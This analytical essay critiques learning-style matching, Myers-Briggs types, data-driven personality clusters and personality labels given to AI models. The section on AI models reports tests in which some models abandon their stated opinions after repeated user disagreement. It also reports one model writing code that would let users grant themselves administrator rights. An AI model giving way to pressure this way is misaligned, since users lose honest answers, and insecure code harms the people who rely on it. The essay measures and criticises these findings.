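That calculation does not fully explain the result, because chance should also produce about as many measures on which matching harmed both groups, and the table of effect sizes contains only three. Something besides chance may be involved, though it need not be learning style. In a 2015 experiment, Moser and Zumbach told students that they were visualisers or verbalisers regardless of their real results. Students did better with lessons that matched the label they were given, but not with lessons that matched their actual style. In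 most of the 21 studies, participants filled in the style questionnaire shortly before the lesson, which may have created similar expectations.

The quality of the studies is another reason for caution. Only five of the 21 met the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government programme that assesses education research, and most of the studies that found a crossover did not. Their results could still be right, since studies often failed because researchers had not reported how reliable their tests were. But the two largest crossovers came from experiments with only 13 language students and 18 trainee pilots. The effects in the language experiment exceeded two standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above about 97% of the class. Teaching rarely has effects that large, and very small samples often exaggerate them.

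Results also varied so much between studies that the average poorly predicts the result of the next study. If the true effects follow a normal distribution with the estimated spread, matching would make learning worse in more than a third of cases. No feature examined, including study quality and the medium of instruction, explained the variation. 85% of the studies also left out people whose scores did not allow a confident classification, which a teacher cannot do with a class.

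The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that reviews research for schools, applied stricter criteria in October 2025 and found no studies that met them. It therefore rates the security of the evidence as extremely low and gives no estimate of the effect. This seems fairer than saying that researchers have shown the effect to be zero. But even if the 2024 figure were exactly right and applied equally to both groups, the School 1 arithmetic would halve it to about 0.16 for a class split evenly between them. The same meta-analysis cites a benefit of 0.32 for splitting multimedia lessons into self-paced segments, which requires only one version of the lesson and no questionnaire.

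### The best case for styles

Defenders can reasonably object that nearly all these experiments concern a choice between listening, reading and looking at pictures. An article in the *Journal of Management Education* in 2026 argued that VARK's faults do not discredit every style theory. Pashler and colleagues conceded much the same in 2008, warning that many versions had never been tested. A short laboratory lesson might also miss effects on motivation that build up over a school year.

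The best candidate they found for a positive result was a 1999 study by Robert Sternberg and colleagues. The team tested 324 gifted high school students and picked 112 who were clearly strongest in analytical, creative or practical ability. These students took a summer psychology course at Yale and were randomly assigned to teaching that emphasised one of the three abilities or memory. Students whose teaching matched their strength did better on two of the three kinds of assessment.

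Pashler and colleagues considered this evidence tenuous. Sternberg's team had removed outlying scores without giving reasons and did not report the plain average scores for each condition. The team had also sorted students by measured ability, so a sound replication would support teaching to students' strengths but leave open whether teachers should follow students' preferences.

An article from the AFT, an American teachers' union, describes another favourable experiment, this one on thinking styles. "Executive" learners, who like to follow directions, were supposed to need clear guidance, and "judicial" learners, who like to evaluate things, plenty of material to compare. Raters preferred the written reflections of students whose online lessons matched their style. As with School 2, an overall advantage for matched students does not show that each group did best with its own lesson.

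Matching teaching to styles unrelated to medium has also failed a proper test. In 2009, Cook and colleagues sorted 123 hospital doctors in training into "sensing" and "intuitive" learners, similar to Kolb's distinction between concrete and abstract. They hypothesised that sensing learners would do better if they saw a problem before the information needed to solve it, and intuitive learners if they saw the information first, but the results did not support this.

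The defenders are right that each theory needs its own test, so VARK's failure does not refute all 71 models in the Coffield review. Likewise, a crossover for Sternberg's three abilities would give a school no reason to buy a VARK questionnaire. A teacher has no good grounds for planning separate lessons around a particular scheme until it has produced a crossover that other researchers can repeat.

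### Adapting to what students know and can do

Different lessons may still suit different learners. Since the 1950s, psychologists have looked for aptitude-treatment interactions, in which the best teaching method depends on a measured characteristic of the learner. That characteristic is usually knowledge or ability, for which the evidence is better than for style, though somewhat inconsistent.

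Prior knowledge is the clearest case. In a 1996 study, McNamara and colleagues found that readers who knew little about a topic learned more from a text that spelled out how its ideas were connected. Readers who already knew a lot could gain a deeper understanding from a text that left them to make some of the connections. A plausible explanation is that people can hold and use only a small amount of information at once in working memory. A beginner has to hold each unfamiliar idea separately while looking for the links, whereas someone who knows the subject can treat several ideas as one, which leaves spare capacity.

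Differences in ability have also produced some crossovers. Cramer and colleagues taught fractions to fourth graders, either with the teacher leading the whole class through each example or with children working at their own pace. They also measured how well the children could mentally reorganise a visual pattern. On the harder problems, children who were good at this learned more from working independently, while children who were weak at it learned more from the teacher-led lessons.

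In a 2007 experiment, Callender and McDaniel added questions to a textbook chapter. The questions helped college students who had difficulty building a coherent picture of what they read, but only with the material the questions covered. Students who were good at building such a picture gained nothing, and remembered less of the other material than when they read the chapter without questions. The experiment used one chapter in a laboratory, so it needs repeating.

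Other attempts to fit the amount of guidance to ability have failed. Janicki and Peterson found no interaction between general ability and teaching method among 117 children learning fractions. In ninth-grade social studies, Peterson and colleagues found the opposite of the expected pattern on multiple-choice questions. Students with high verbal ability did better with conventional lectures, and students with low verbal ability did better when they researched or debated the topic themselves. The researchers suggested that lectures had demanded more of students, who had to follow, take notes and memorise at the same time. Pashler and colleagues concluded that specific mental processes were probably a better basis for adapting lessons than broad measures of ability.

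Teachers can also measure prior knowledge more directly than learning style. A short quiz on fractions tests whether a student can add them, while a learning-style questionnaire records how the student says they would like to be taught. The quiz result will change too, often within weeks, but a change usually means the student has learned something and is ready for a different lesson.

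## Myers-Briggs types and the search for clusters in human personality

The experiments on matched teaching assumed that the types existed and tested whether they were useful. Personality psychologists have spent more effort on whether people fall into distinct types. The best-known typology in that debate is the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which the Coffield review included among its learning-style models.

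### Sixteen types from four scales

Katharine Briggs and her daughter Isabel Myers, neither of them a psychologist, based the indicator on Jung's theory of psychological types and produced the first version in 1943. It has four scales, each with two poles:

- Extraversion or Introversion (E or I): whether a person turns mainly to the outer world or the inner one.
- Sensing or Intuition (S or N): whether they take in concrete details or look for patterns.
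- Thinking or Feeling (T or F): how they make decisions.
- Judging or Perceiving (J or P): whether they like to have things settled or keep them open.

Most questions offer two options, such as "scheduled" and "unplanned". On each scale, the respondent gets the letter for the pole their answers favour. Four two-way splits make 2⁴ = 16 types, such as ISTJ and ENFP.

About a third of people who retake the Myers-Briggs questionnaire after four weeks get a different type, according to figures from its publisher, The Myers-Briggs Company. For the version introduced in 1998, the company reports that 65% of respondents got the same four letters and 93% got at least three the same, but it quotes these figures without a sample size. Critics often say that half of respondents get a different type after five weeks. *A Critique of The Myers Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* quotes the psychologist David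 Pittenger giving this figure in 1993 and 2005. The company traces it to a 1979 study and objects that the questionnaire has changed since then.

The individual scales are much steadier, with one-month retest correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. These figures are compatible. If four independent scales each had a retest correlation of 0.95, the same-side formula used for Kolb's inventory implies that 65% of people would get the same four letters again and 95% would get at least three of them. The company also reports correlations of 0.57 to 0.81 over intervals of up to four years, which imply that only 23% to 41% of people would get the same type again.

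The types have not been much help in predicting careers. Dollar and Schroeder (2004), in *A Longitudinal Study of Myers-Briggs Personality Types in Air Traffic Controllers*, followed 6,420 people who took the indicator when they began training in the United States between 1982 and 1985. Thinking types made up 83% of the male trainees, compared with 69% of men in general. But they were 82% of the trainees who passed the initial training and 80% of those who did not, so being a Thinking type was almost no help in predicting who would pass. It was slightly more closely related to promotion. Based on the published percentages, about 20% of the Thinking types who qualified as controllers later became supervisors or managers, compared with 14% of the Feeling types. Dollar and Schroeder concluded that the relationships were too weak to help with selection. The company agrees that the indicator was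 not designed to predict success in an occupation.

Trait scores seem to predict life outcomes better than types do. Ferretti, Greenberg and Nnaemeka, writing for the website Clearer Thinking, compared a test of Jungian types with the Big Five, the traits that most personality researchers use: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Adding the Jungian test to the Big Five did not significantly improve predictions of life outcomes. However, participants felt better after reading their Jungian results than after reading their Big Five results, perhaps because "Thinking" sounds more flattering than "low agreeableness".

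### Two humps or one

The company's main reply to such comparisons is that the indicator identifies preferences rather than measuring traits. It compares this to asking which hand a person prefers, since most people use both hands without being ambidextrous. The company also cites correlations with other tests, including the Big Five, as evidence that the preferences are not artificial. This second argument is weak because labels that divide a continuous trait, such as "tall" and "short" for height, also correlate with other measures.

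The comparison with handedness is more useful because it suggests a test. If introverts and extraverts differ as left-handers and right-handers do, most scores should be towards one end or the other, with few in the middle. Some early groups did show something like this. Lord (1958), in *Multimodal Score Distributions on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator*, devised a significance test for whether chance could explain the multiple humps in data from a large sample of undergraduates. Later studies have generally found a single hump, somewhat flatter than a normal curve, so many people score close to the cut-off between the two types.

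The retest figures are also consistent with a single hump, because the same-side formula closely matches the company's percentages and assumes one hump with the cut-off at its midpoint. If the scores formed two well-separated humps, hardly anyone would cross the cut-off on retest at a correlation of 0.95. The close match may be partly luck, since the company's percentages and correlations come from different publications.

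A single hump does not rule out categories, though. Suppose people are split evenly between two categories, and scores within each are normal with a standard deviation of 1. If the two averages are a distance *d* apart, the curvature of the combined distribution halfway between them is proportional to (*d*/2)² − 1, so there is a dip in the middle only when *d* is greater than 2. Two real categories with averages 1.5 standard deviations apart would produce one rather flat hump, which is close to what the later studies found.

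### Taxometric analysis

Researchers need more than one measure to detect categories that overlap this much. Taxometric analysis, which the psychologist Paul Meehl and colleagues developed, uses the relationships among several measures to test whether a characteristic is categorical or continuous.

One common version uses three measures, such as three sets of questions about introversion. Suppose introverts and extraverts are real categories, and the measures are unrelated within each category. In a mixed group, the first two measures will still vary together, because introverts score higher on both on average. If a share *p* of the group are introverts, the covariance between the two measures is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*₁*d*₂, where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the differences between the category averages.

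The researcher then sorts everyone by the third measure and divides them into slices. The slices at the two ends contain nearly all extraverts or nearly all introverts, so *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero. The covariance peaks in a slice between them that has equal numbers of both. If the average extravert and the average introvert differ by 2 points on each of the other two measures, the covariance is 1 in that slice and 0.04 in one that is 99% introverts. If people instead fall on a continuum, the slices don't mix two types, and the covariance should be roughly the same in every slice.

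Real data rarely produce such tidy curves, and for many years researchers judged them by eye. Nine of the first ten taxometric studies of personality reported a type. In 2007, John Ruscio and colleagues introduced a stricter method. They simulated two datasets to match the real data, one with categories and one with a continuum, and calculated which dataset's curve was closer to the real one. Their index is 0.5 when both fit equally well. Values above 0.55 support categories, and those below 0.45 support a continuum. In later simulations, where the researchers knew the right answer, the index averaged over several procedures was correct 99.4% of the time.

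*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) pooled 317 findings that used this index, on subjects from depression to religious belief. A continuum was favoured in 240, categories in 53, and 24 were ambiguous. The average index was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. Normal personality was among the areas with strong evidence for a continuum. Among 185 other findings that did not use the index, 58% favoured categories, compared with 17% of those that did. The method used in the early studies probably produced many of the personality types they reported.

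Two findings make it less likely that the newer method missed categories, especially rare ones. Larger samples, which should make rare categories easier to find, did not produce more of them, and the method did detect expected categories, such as biological sex. Six psychological candidates remained, including autism and problem gambling, though most had only one independent replication. Haslam and colleagues concluded that further taxometric studies of normal personality would have little value.

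These studies usually examine one characteristic at a time. Even if extraversion and conscientiousness are both continuous, certain combinations of them could be unusually common. The best-known modern claim for personality types is about such combinations.

### Four clusters in 1.5 million questionnaires

Gerlach, Farb and colleagues (2018), in *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*, looked for common combinations of the Big Five traits in four data sets with more than 1.5 million participants. In the data set they released with their code, 145,388 people answered 300 questions each. Factor analysis turned the answers into five scores per person, making each respondent a point in a five-dimensional space.

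The team first used traditional clustering algorithms, which produced 16 types. In Northwestern University's *personality types are real after all* (2018), William Revelle, the psychologist on the team, calls this result "ridiculous" given the literature he knew. He had believed that there were no types, and he challenged his colleagues to improve the analysis.

They did so in two steps. The first was to fit a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the cloud of points as the sum of several bell-shaped clouds. The density at a point *x* is

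*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*N*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*N*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₖ*N*ₖ(*x*),

where each *N* is a five-dimensional normal distribution with its own centre and spread, and the weights *w* add up to 1. More clouds always fit the data at least as well, so the team chose their number, *k*, with a criterion that penalises each extra parameter. This suggested 13 clusters.

The second step was a null model, a version of the data without the structure that the researchers hope to find. Amaral Lab's *Personality Types*, the team's published code, compares the density of respondents at each cluster's centre with the density at the same point in randomised data. The randomised data keep the overall distribution of each trait but remove any relationship between traits, as if each respondent's neuroticism score came from one stranger and their extraversion score from another. A cluster counted as meaningful only if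 its centre was significantly denser than the same point in the randomised data.

Nine of the 13 clusters failed. Ones and Wiernik, in *On “New” Personality Types*, describe the four that were left:

| Cluster | Trait scores |
|---|---|
| Average | Within one standard deviation of the mean on all five traits |
| Role Model | Low neuroticism, high on the other four |
| Reserved | Low neuroticism and openness |
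| Self-Centered | High extraversion; low agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness |

The nine clusters that failed may be the study's most useful result. A standard mixture model, applied to an enormous sample, found 13 clusters, but nine were no more crowded than one would expect from unrelated traits. Researchers who stopped after fitting the model could have reported all 13 as personality types.

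### How many people have a type

In 2019, Jan-Philipp Freudenstein and colleagues published a critique titled *Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive*. Their own analysis also found four meaningful types, and they agreed that the method improved on earlier ones. But only 42% of respondents belonged to exactly one of the four types, and some of the other data sets produced more than four meaningful clusters. They urged practitioners to keep using trait scores.

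Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral (2019) replied in the same journal. They fully agreed that practitioners should not use typologies yet, and they accepted the 42%, but they denied that a model of personality has to cover everyone. They pointed out that the four ancient temperaments cover everyone, yet the evidence for them is weak. They attributed the extra clusters to shorter questionnaires, which measure each trait less precisely. Removing questions from their main data set had also increased the number of meaningful clusters. They therefore claimed to have found only the types that appeared in all the data sets. Ones and Wiernik, however, describe two of the four types as fairly consistent across the data sets and the other two as present in only three.

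The reply is reasonable as a defence of a scientific finding, since a region can be unusually crowded even if most people are elsewhere. But it is little help to anyone who wants to assign people to types. Gerlach and colleagues suggested that it would be better to count only people close to a cluster's centre. With a maximum distance of 0.8, where each trait is measured in standard deviations, 98% of the people assigned belong to a single type, but the rule leaves 95% of respondents without a type.

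Measurement error is a problem even for those 5%. Gerlach and colleagues note that the reliability of a trait score is typically no higher than 0.8, so a person's true score is uncertain by √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 standard deviations. They rightly argue that trait scores therefore need caution too. Someone with an exactly average score differs significantly from only about 40% of other respondents. But assigning someone to a type combines the errors of all five scores. If the errors are normal and independent, the typical distance between a person's estimated and true positions is √(5 × 0.4²), or about 0.89, which is more than the radius of 0.8. Even a person whose estimated position is exactly at the centre of a cluster has only about a 45% chance of truly being within that radius.

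Ones and Wiernik see little point in telling people that they are "average" because most people will be, but this is probably an exaggeration. About 68% of people are within one standard deviation of the mean on any one trait, but if the traits are independent, only 0.68⁵, or about 15%, are that close on all five. Their stronger objection is that replacing scores with types loses predictive information. The evidence for the four clusters does not weaken this objection, because it concerns how common certain combinations of traits are, not what people with those combinations go on to do.

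A fair test would compare how well the types and the scores predict a separately measured outcome. *The economics of global personality diversity* (2025) illustrates an easy mistake. It sorts people within one country into personality archetypes and estimates what share of each archetype has the personality of a successful entrepreneur, but the formula for this estimate uses the same 30 personality scores that describe the archetypes. Groups with different scores will usually get different estimates, whether or not the archetypes are real.

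### Choosing the null model

Gerlach and colleagues' randomised data rule out the possibility that the traits are unrelated and a region is crowded by chance, but not that the traits are related and continuous. For example, if height and weight are both normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, a point one standard deviation above average on both is about 61% more crowded than in shuffled data, even though the population has a single centre and no gaps. In the personality data, the excess around the Reserved type was at most about 75%. Ones and Wiernik make a similar point about the Big Five, whose correlations make some combinations more common than others, and compare the clusters to "lumps in the batter".

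The full procedure can find false clusters when the data are both correlated and skewed, with a longer tail on one side. Correlation alone would not usually cause this, because a single bell-shaped cloud can be stretched to fit correlated data such as height and weight. But a mixture model can only reproduce a skewed shape by adding several clouds together, and some of these may pass the comparison with randomised data. Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in a commentary on the study. They applied the same procedure to artificial data on two related traits, generated from a skewed distribution with one hump and no clusters. The best model had seven components, and three of them passed as "meaningful". About 45% of the artificial respondents belonged to one of these three, close to the 42% in Freudenstein's analysis.

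The real scores were also skewed, and the traits were not fully independent. Katahira and colleagues did not work out how much this affected the four types, so their simulation weakens the evidence for the types but does not show that they are false.

Other studies have not settled on the same types. According to *Personality types revisited*, several studies with more than 1,000 participants supported five clusters, while others supported three. One team found three in a German sample and four in an Australian one. Two of the types in the 1.5-million-person study had profiles that earlier researchers had not found. More recently, *Not My Truce* (2026) sorted 267 people into three personality clusters. Their silhouette score, which measures how well clusters are separated, was only 0.197, where 1 would be near-perfect separation. The paper cites an earlier study of 22,820 people with scores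 of about 0.08, and interprets its own clusters as degrees of similarity to a prototype.

Finding the same clusters again would be necessary to show that they are real, but not sufficient. An algorithm that has to divide people into two clusters by height and weight will return big people and small people in every new sample, because height and weight are correlated. Similarly, a questionnaire that produces skewed scores will probably do so with the next 100,000 respondents, and the same false clusters may reappear.

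A cluster is therefore evidence for a type only if a suitable null model cannot account for it and it reappears in new data. The null model should have the same skew, correlations and measurement error as the real data, and differ only in having no types. Researchers should fix the position of each cluster before looking at the new sample, and preferably measure the traits in that sample with a different questionnaire. For the four personality types, Katahira and colleagues think that even comparing the clusters with a suitable null model may require new statistical methods, because it is hard to describe the skew of several related traits at once.

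## Type codes and job titles given to AI models

The search for human personality clusters drew on more than a million respondents, and researchers still dispute the four types it found. People who sort AI models have far fewer cases. One recent scheme gives four-letter codes to ten models, and another gives job titles and nicknames to five. Both rely mainly on what the models do in set tasks, and both publish the scores behind the names, so readers can work out how much the names add to the scores.

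### A Myers-Briggs for models

Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, presents the Model Temperament Index, which Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, also calls "MBTI for AI models". It has four axes, each with two poles and two letters:

- Reactivity (Fluid or Anchored, F or A): how much the model's answers change when the circumstances change but the task does not. The model answers matched prompts that differ in wording, in setting (a hospital or a boardroom), in whether they mention gains or losses, or in whether someone is observing.
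- Compliance (Guided or Independent, G or I): whether the model gives way. The main test asks for its opinion on a debatable topic, such as whether remote work is more productive, and then disagrees with it for five turns. The disagreement starts politely and ends by questioning the model's competence. The score is the share of topics on which the model changes its position.
- Sociality (Connected or Solitary, C or S): how much attention the model gives to people's feelings without being asked. One test requests ways to shorten a project, with and without the information that the team is exhausted.
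- Resilience (Tough or Brittle, T or B): how well the model copes with too much information, contradictory information and false premises. The score is the quality of its answers under stress divided by their quality without it.

The first three axes have a middle band, which the code shows as a dash. Reactivity, for example, is Fluid above 0.30, Anchored below 0.20 and a dash in between. The middle band is 0.30 to 0.60 for Compliance and 0.15 to 0.25 for Sociality. Resilience has a single cut-off at 0.70. With the dashes, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 possible codes, although Jeong describes the result as 2⁴ = 16 types.

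Jeong tested ten small open models, each with 1.7 to 9 billion weights, from eight organisations. One of them, Llama 3.1 base, had been pre-trained but not trained as an assistant. The last column below shows the result of applying the stated cut-offs to the published scores.

| Model | Reactivity | Compliance | Sociality | Resilience | Published code | Code by the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
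| Llama 3.1 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.95 | A–ST | A–ST |
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.95 | FGST | FG–T |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.94 | FICT | FICT |
| Qwen3 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.92 | AICT | –ICT |
| Gemma 2 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.97 | AGCT | –GCT |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.96 | FIST | FI–T |
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.54 | FISB | FISB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.75 | F–CT | F–CT |
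| Gemma 3 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.97 | A–CT | A–CT |
| SmolLM2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.93 | FGST | –GST |

Jeong counts eight different codes, but the published profiles contain nine, and only Mistral and SmolLM2 share one. Five of the codes do not match the stated cut-offs. If they did, every model would have a different code.

This is roughly what one would expect if the models did not form types. Ten models assigned at random to 54 equally likely codes would receive about nine different codes on average (54 × (1 − (53/54)¹⁰)). A sample of ten models is too small to rule out a few common types in a larger population, but these results give no evidence of them.

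Jeong chose the cut-offs by looking for natural gaps in the scores of the same ten models, and admits that this is circular. Any ten numbers have gaps between them, so there is always somewhere to draw a line. Jeong calls the cut-offs provisional and plans to check them on other models. Moving them by 0.05 would reclassify two or three of the ten models.

### What a letter leaves out

The Compliance axis has a second test, which measures whether a model obeys formatting instructions such as writing exactly three sentences, but the letter depends only on the opinion test. Among the nine models trained as assistants, scores on the formatting test did not correlate with how often a model changed its opinion (*r* = 0.002).

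The type labels could badly mislead a company that wants a model to follow its instructions, because it might choose a Guided model over an Independent one. Qwen3 is Independent because it never changed its stated opinion, but it had the highest score of the nine models for following formatting instructions, 0.95. SmolLM2 is Guided because it changed its stated opinion on 70% of topics, but it had the lowest formatting score, 0.68.

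With so few models, a correlation near zero is weak evidence that the two parts of Compliance are independent. The 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.66 to 0.67. Jeong adds that most of the formatting scores were close together, which pushes a correlation towards zero. But Qwen3 and SmolLM2 are enough to show that one letter cannot stand for both kinds of compliance, whatever the exact correlation.

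Models that did better on one part of Resilience, coping with too much information, tended to do worse on the other, rejecting false premises such as the claim that Seoul is no longer the capital of South Korea (*r* = −0.48). Among nine models, a correlation this strong in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five, so the pattern may be due to chance. Still, averaging the two parts can produce an odd label. DeepSeek-R1 kept only 51% of its normal quality when overloaded with information, well below the 70% cut-off, but 97% when given false premises. Its average of 0.75 makes it Tough, as are eight of the other nine models, so the letter does little except separate the base model from the rest.

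The name of an axis also does not always match its score. Under the scoring rules, Reactivity on tasks is the average of the change in keywords and the change in length between matched answers. But for all ten models, the published score equals the change in length alone. Six models are classed as Fluid on that score, and only the base model would be if the two changes were averaged. In the published codes, Fluid therefore mostly means that the length of a model's answers varies.

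The sociality score depends largely on counting words that suggest concern for people. These include "team" and "morale", which both appear in the emotional version of the project prompt. A model can therefore raise its score by repeating the user's words, even if it offers little sympathy. Jeong acknowledges that word counts are an imperfect measure of sociality and wants human raters to check some of the scores.

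### Whether the code would stay the same

Jeong reports no retest. Every model ran at temperature zero, which removes chance from the choice of each token, so repeating exactly the same prompts should produce the same answers and the same type code. That makes the study easy to reproduce, but getting the same code again would be little evidence that the test is reliable.

A more useful retest would use new questions of the same kind. The published Compliance scores are all multiples of 0.1, which suggests ten topics per model. If so, Mistral and SmolLM2 would each have lost their G by holding firm on one more topic, and DeepSeek-R1 would likewise have changed from a dash to an I. If a model gives way on 70% of all such topics, and the topics are independent, then by the binomial distribution it would get a G on about 65% of ten-topic tests and a dash on nearly all the others. Two different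 sets of topics would give it the same result only about 54% of the time, and Compliance is one of four places in the code.

The prompt matters too. All ten models ran with their default system prompt and no special instructions. Jeong's theory treats a model and its instructions together as an "agent", so a new system prompt creates a new agent, possibly with a different profile. On this theory, the Index's code for a model may not describe the same model after a business has given it instructions on handling refunds. A study that varies the prompts is planned.

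There is some evidence on whether the codes predict behaviour elsewhere, but only for four models that had also played games against other models. Jeong matched each model's code to its style of play after the games. In one game that tests trust, Mistral (Solitary) and EXAONE (Connected) both cooperated every time. Qwen3 had the highest Sociality score of all ten models but cooperated least of the four, 65% of the time. Jeong takes this as a sign that attention to users and cooperation with other models differ, and says that quantitative predictions are still to come.

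### Five coders with job titles

Sonar, a company that sells software for checking code, took a less formal approach. For Sonar's *The Coding Personalities of Leading LLMs* (2025), five models each attempted 4,442 programming tasks in Java. The company's product, SonarQube, then searched the code for bugs, security vulnerabilities and "code smells", which are signs that code will be hard to maintain. Sonar gave each model an archetype:

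| Archetype | Model | Tests passed | Lines of code | Cognitive complexity | Issues per 1,000 lines | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior architect | Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 370,816 | 47,649 | 19.5 | 5.1% |
| Balanced predecessor | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 288,126 | 42,220 | 22.8 | 16.4% |
| Efficient generalist | GPT-4o | 69.7% | 209,994 | 26,450 | 26.1 | 4.4% |
| Unfulfilled promise | Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 196,927 | 20,811 | 26.2 | 7.3% |
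| Rapid prototyper | OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 120,288 | 13,965 | 32.5 | 9.9% |

Cognitive complexity measures how hard code is for a person to follow, and the table gives the total over all the tasks. The five models rank in the same order on pass rate, lines of code and complexity, and in the reverse order on issue density. Comment density is the only measure that fits neither order.

A single scale therefore captures much of the information in the job titles. Models at one end pass more tests and write longer code with fewer issues per line, while models at the other end do the reverse. Someone who knew a model's place on that scale could guess most of its row in the table without knowing its job title.

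The four measures overlap, so their agreement is less impressive. Longer code usually has a higher total complexity, and more lines also lower the number of issues per line. Dividing complexity by lines of code changes the order, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and Llama last. The link between pass rate and length is more informative, because an unrelated measure would match the order of the pass rates by chance only one time in 120. The order of the bottom two models is still uncertain, though. Only 543 of the tasks came with tests, and Llama passed about six more of them than OpenCoder, which did better on one of the two sets of tests.

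The archetypes also depend on the choice of denominator. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025), a technical paper from Sonar, uses the same data but divides each model's issues by the number of tasks it passed, estimated from its pass rate. By this measure, OpenCoder has the fewest issues, 1.45 per passing task, and Claude Sonnet 4 has the most, 2.11. The main report calls OpenCoder a "technical debt machine" because of its issues per line, but a team that cared about issues per finished task would have little reason to use that label.

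Sabra and colleagues say they aimed to highlight shared weaknesses, not to rank the models. Between 90% and 93% of each model's issues were code smells, 5% to 8% were bugs and about 2% were vulnerabilities. On that evidence, the five models are more alike than their job titles suggest.

Some parts of the titles are not based on measured behaviour. OpenCoder may well be "rapid", but none of the published figures measures speed. "Unfulfilled promise" compares Llama with what Sonar expected from a model of its size and backing, and "balanced predecessor" partly describes when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

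The full descriptions contain useful details that the gradient would miss. Mistakes in control flow, the order in which a program carries out its steps, made up 48% of GPT-4o's bugs, compared with 15% to 31% for the other models. Almost 10% of Claude Sonnet 4's bugs involved concurrency, where parts of a program run at the same time, compared with less than 3% for each of the others. A team writing multi-threaded software would want to know about the concurrency bugs, but could not infer them from the job title "senior architect".

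Sonar warns that teams may trust Claude Sonnet 4's code too much because it looks sophisticated. The title Sonar gives the model might add to this excessive trust, because most people associate that title with experience and good judgement.

### A sixth model and a sixth name

When OpenAI released GPT-5, Sonar ran it on the same tasks at its lowest reasoning setting, which limits how much the model works through a problem before answering. It passed about 75% of the tests, second only to Claude Sonnet 4, but wrote 490,010 lines of code, over 30% more than any other model. Sonar noted that this broke the earlier trend, then added a sixth archetype, the "baseline performer", for a model that was strong on security but wrote long, hard-to-maintain code.

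Sonar had not published a rule for assigning new models to its archetypes, so nobody could tell from the first five descriptions whether GPT-5 was another senior architect or something else. The Index is better in this respect because anyone can apply its cut-offs to an eleventh model, though Jeong did not always follow them.

GPT-5's behaviour can also change a lot with its reasoning setting. Sarkar compared the model at four levels of reasoning in *How Reasoning Impacts LLM Coding Models*. Between the lowest and highest levels, its output grew from 490,010 to 727,154 lines, an increase almost as large as the gap between the senior architect and the rapid prototyper. Its pass rate rose from 75% to 82%. Control-flow mistakes fell from 24% of its bugs to 13%, while concurrency bugs rose from 20% to 38%. Sarkar did not say whether the title "baseline performer" applied to all four versions.

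Complexity per line was much steadier, staying between 0.21 and 0.23 at every level, well above GPT-4o's 0.13. Sarkar reasonably concludes that GPT-5 has an inherently complex coding style. This is fairly good evidence of a stable trait, though not of a type, because it shows only that one score stays about the same when the setting changes.

Sonar replaced the archetypes with a chart for its later leaderboard. In *New data on code quality*, Sarkar plots newer models by pass rate and cognitive complexity, with bubble size showing how much code each model wrote. Sarkar still reports that better-performing models tend to write longer and more complex code. However, Gemini 3 Pro passed 82% of the tests with short, fairly simple code, and had the highest issue density of the recent models. GPT-5.2 High wrote the most code, 974,379 lines, but came third on pass rate. The single gradient that described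 the first five models does not describe these well, and a chart can show the exceptions without a new nickname for each.

Sonar still uses the phrase "coding personality" in its explanation of the leaderboard, but there it means five sets of scores: correctness, complexity, security, reliability and maintainability. Sonar adjusts the last four for the amount of code, so a model's code no longer looks complex just because there is a lot of it.

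The scores also seem to be repeatable. Sarkar's *OpenAI GPT-5.5* reports ten runs of that model at temperature 1.0, which lets chance affect the answers. The model passed 78.7% of the tests, wrote 703,324 lines and had 75 vulnerabilities per million lines. Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra*, which used GPT-5.5 again as a baseline, gives figures of 78.7%, 702,720 and 68. The paper does not make clear whether GPT-5.5 wrote all of its code afresh, so this may not be a fully independent retest. With more than 4,000 tasks, though, averages should vary little from run to run. No one has tested whether the archetypes are repeatable, and it is hard to see how anyone could without a rule for assigning them.

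Other personalities in Sonar's posts are based on much less evidence. In *Code generation tradeoffs*, Carlsen-Phelan gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 one prompt each, asking for a searchable directory of users. Opus 4.5's code was untidy but had no security issues. Opus 4.6 wrote cleaner code, but it would have let users overwrite protected fields and possibly give themselves administrator rights. Carlsen-Phelan concludes that the two have "different personalities", one conservative and the other overly trusting. But this difference in security comes from one program per model, and a second attempt could easily have given a different result.

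Sonar has a commercial interest in presenting every model as talented but flawed in its own way, because it tells readers that its product will keep code up to standard whichever coding personality they "hire". The counts may be sound, and they are specific enough for others to check. The commercial interest is more likely to have influenced the names, which no measurement determines.

### Nearly one type per model

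One scheme gave nine codes to ten models, and the other gave six archetypes to six models. A typology is supposed to save effort by letting people apply what they know about some members of a type to the others. If a doctor learns that a new patient has blood group O, she can use what others have learned from millions of people with the same group. Someone who learns that a model is the "efficient generalist" can use only what Sonar learned from GPT-4o, the only model of that type.

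The types are also almost impossible to test, because nearly all of them have only one member. The usual test is to check whether models of the same type resemble each other in ways that the type's definition does not mention, which requires at least two models of that type. In the Index, only Mistral and SmolLM2 share a type, and their formatting scores of 0.89 and 0.68 are almost as far apart as those of any two of the nine assistant models.

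More models would help only if they fell into a small number of codes. If a hundred models filled 45 of the 54 codes, most of those codes would still have only two or three models each. A shorter code would produce larger groups, but each letter would have to cover even more varied behaviour than Compliance does now.

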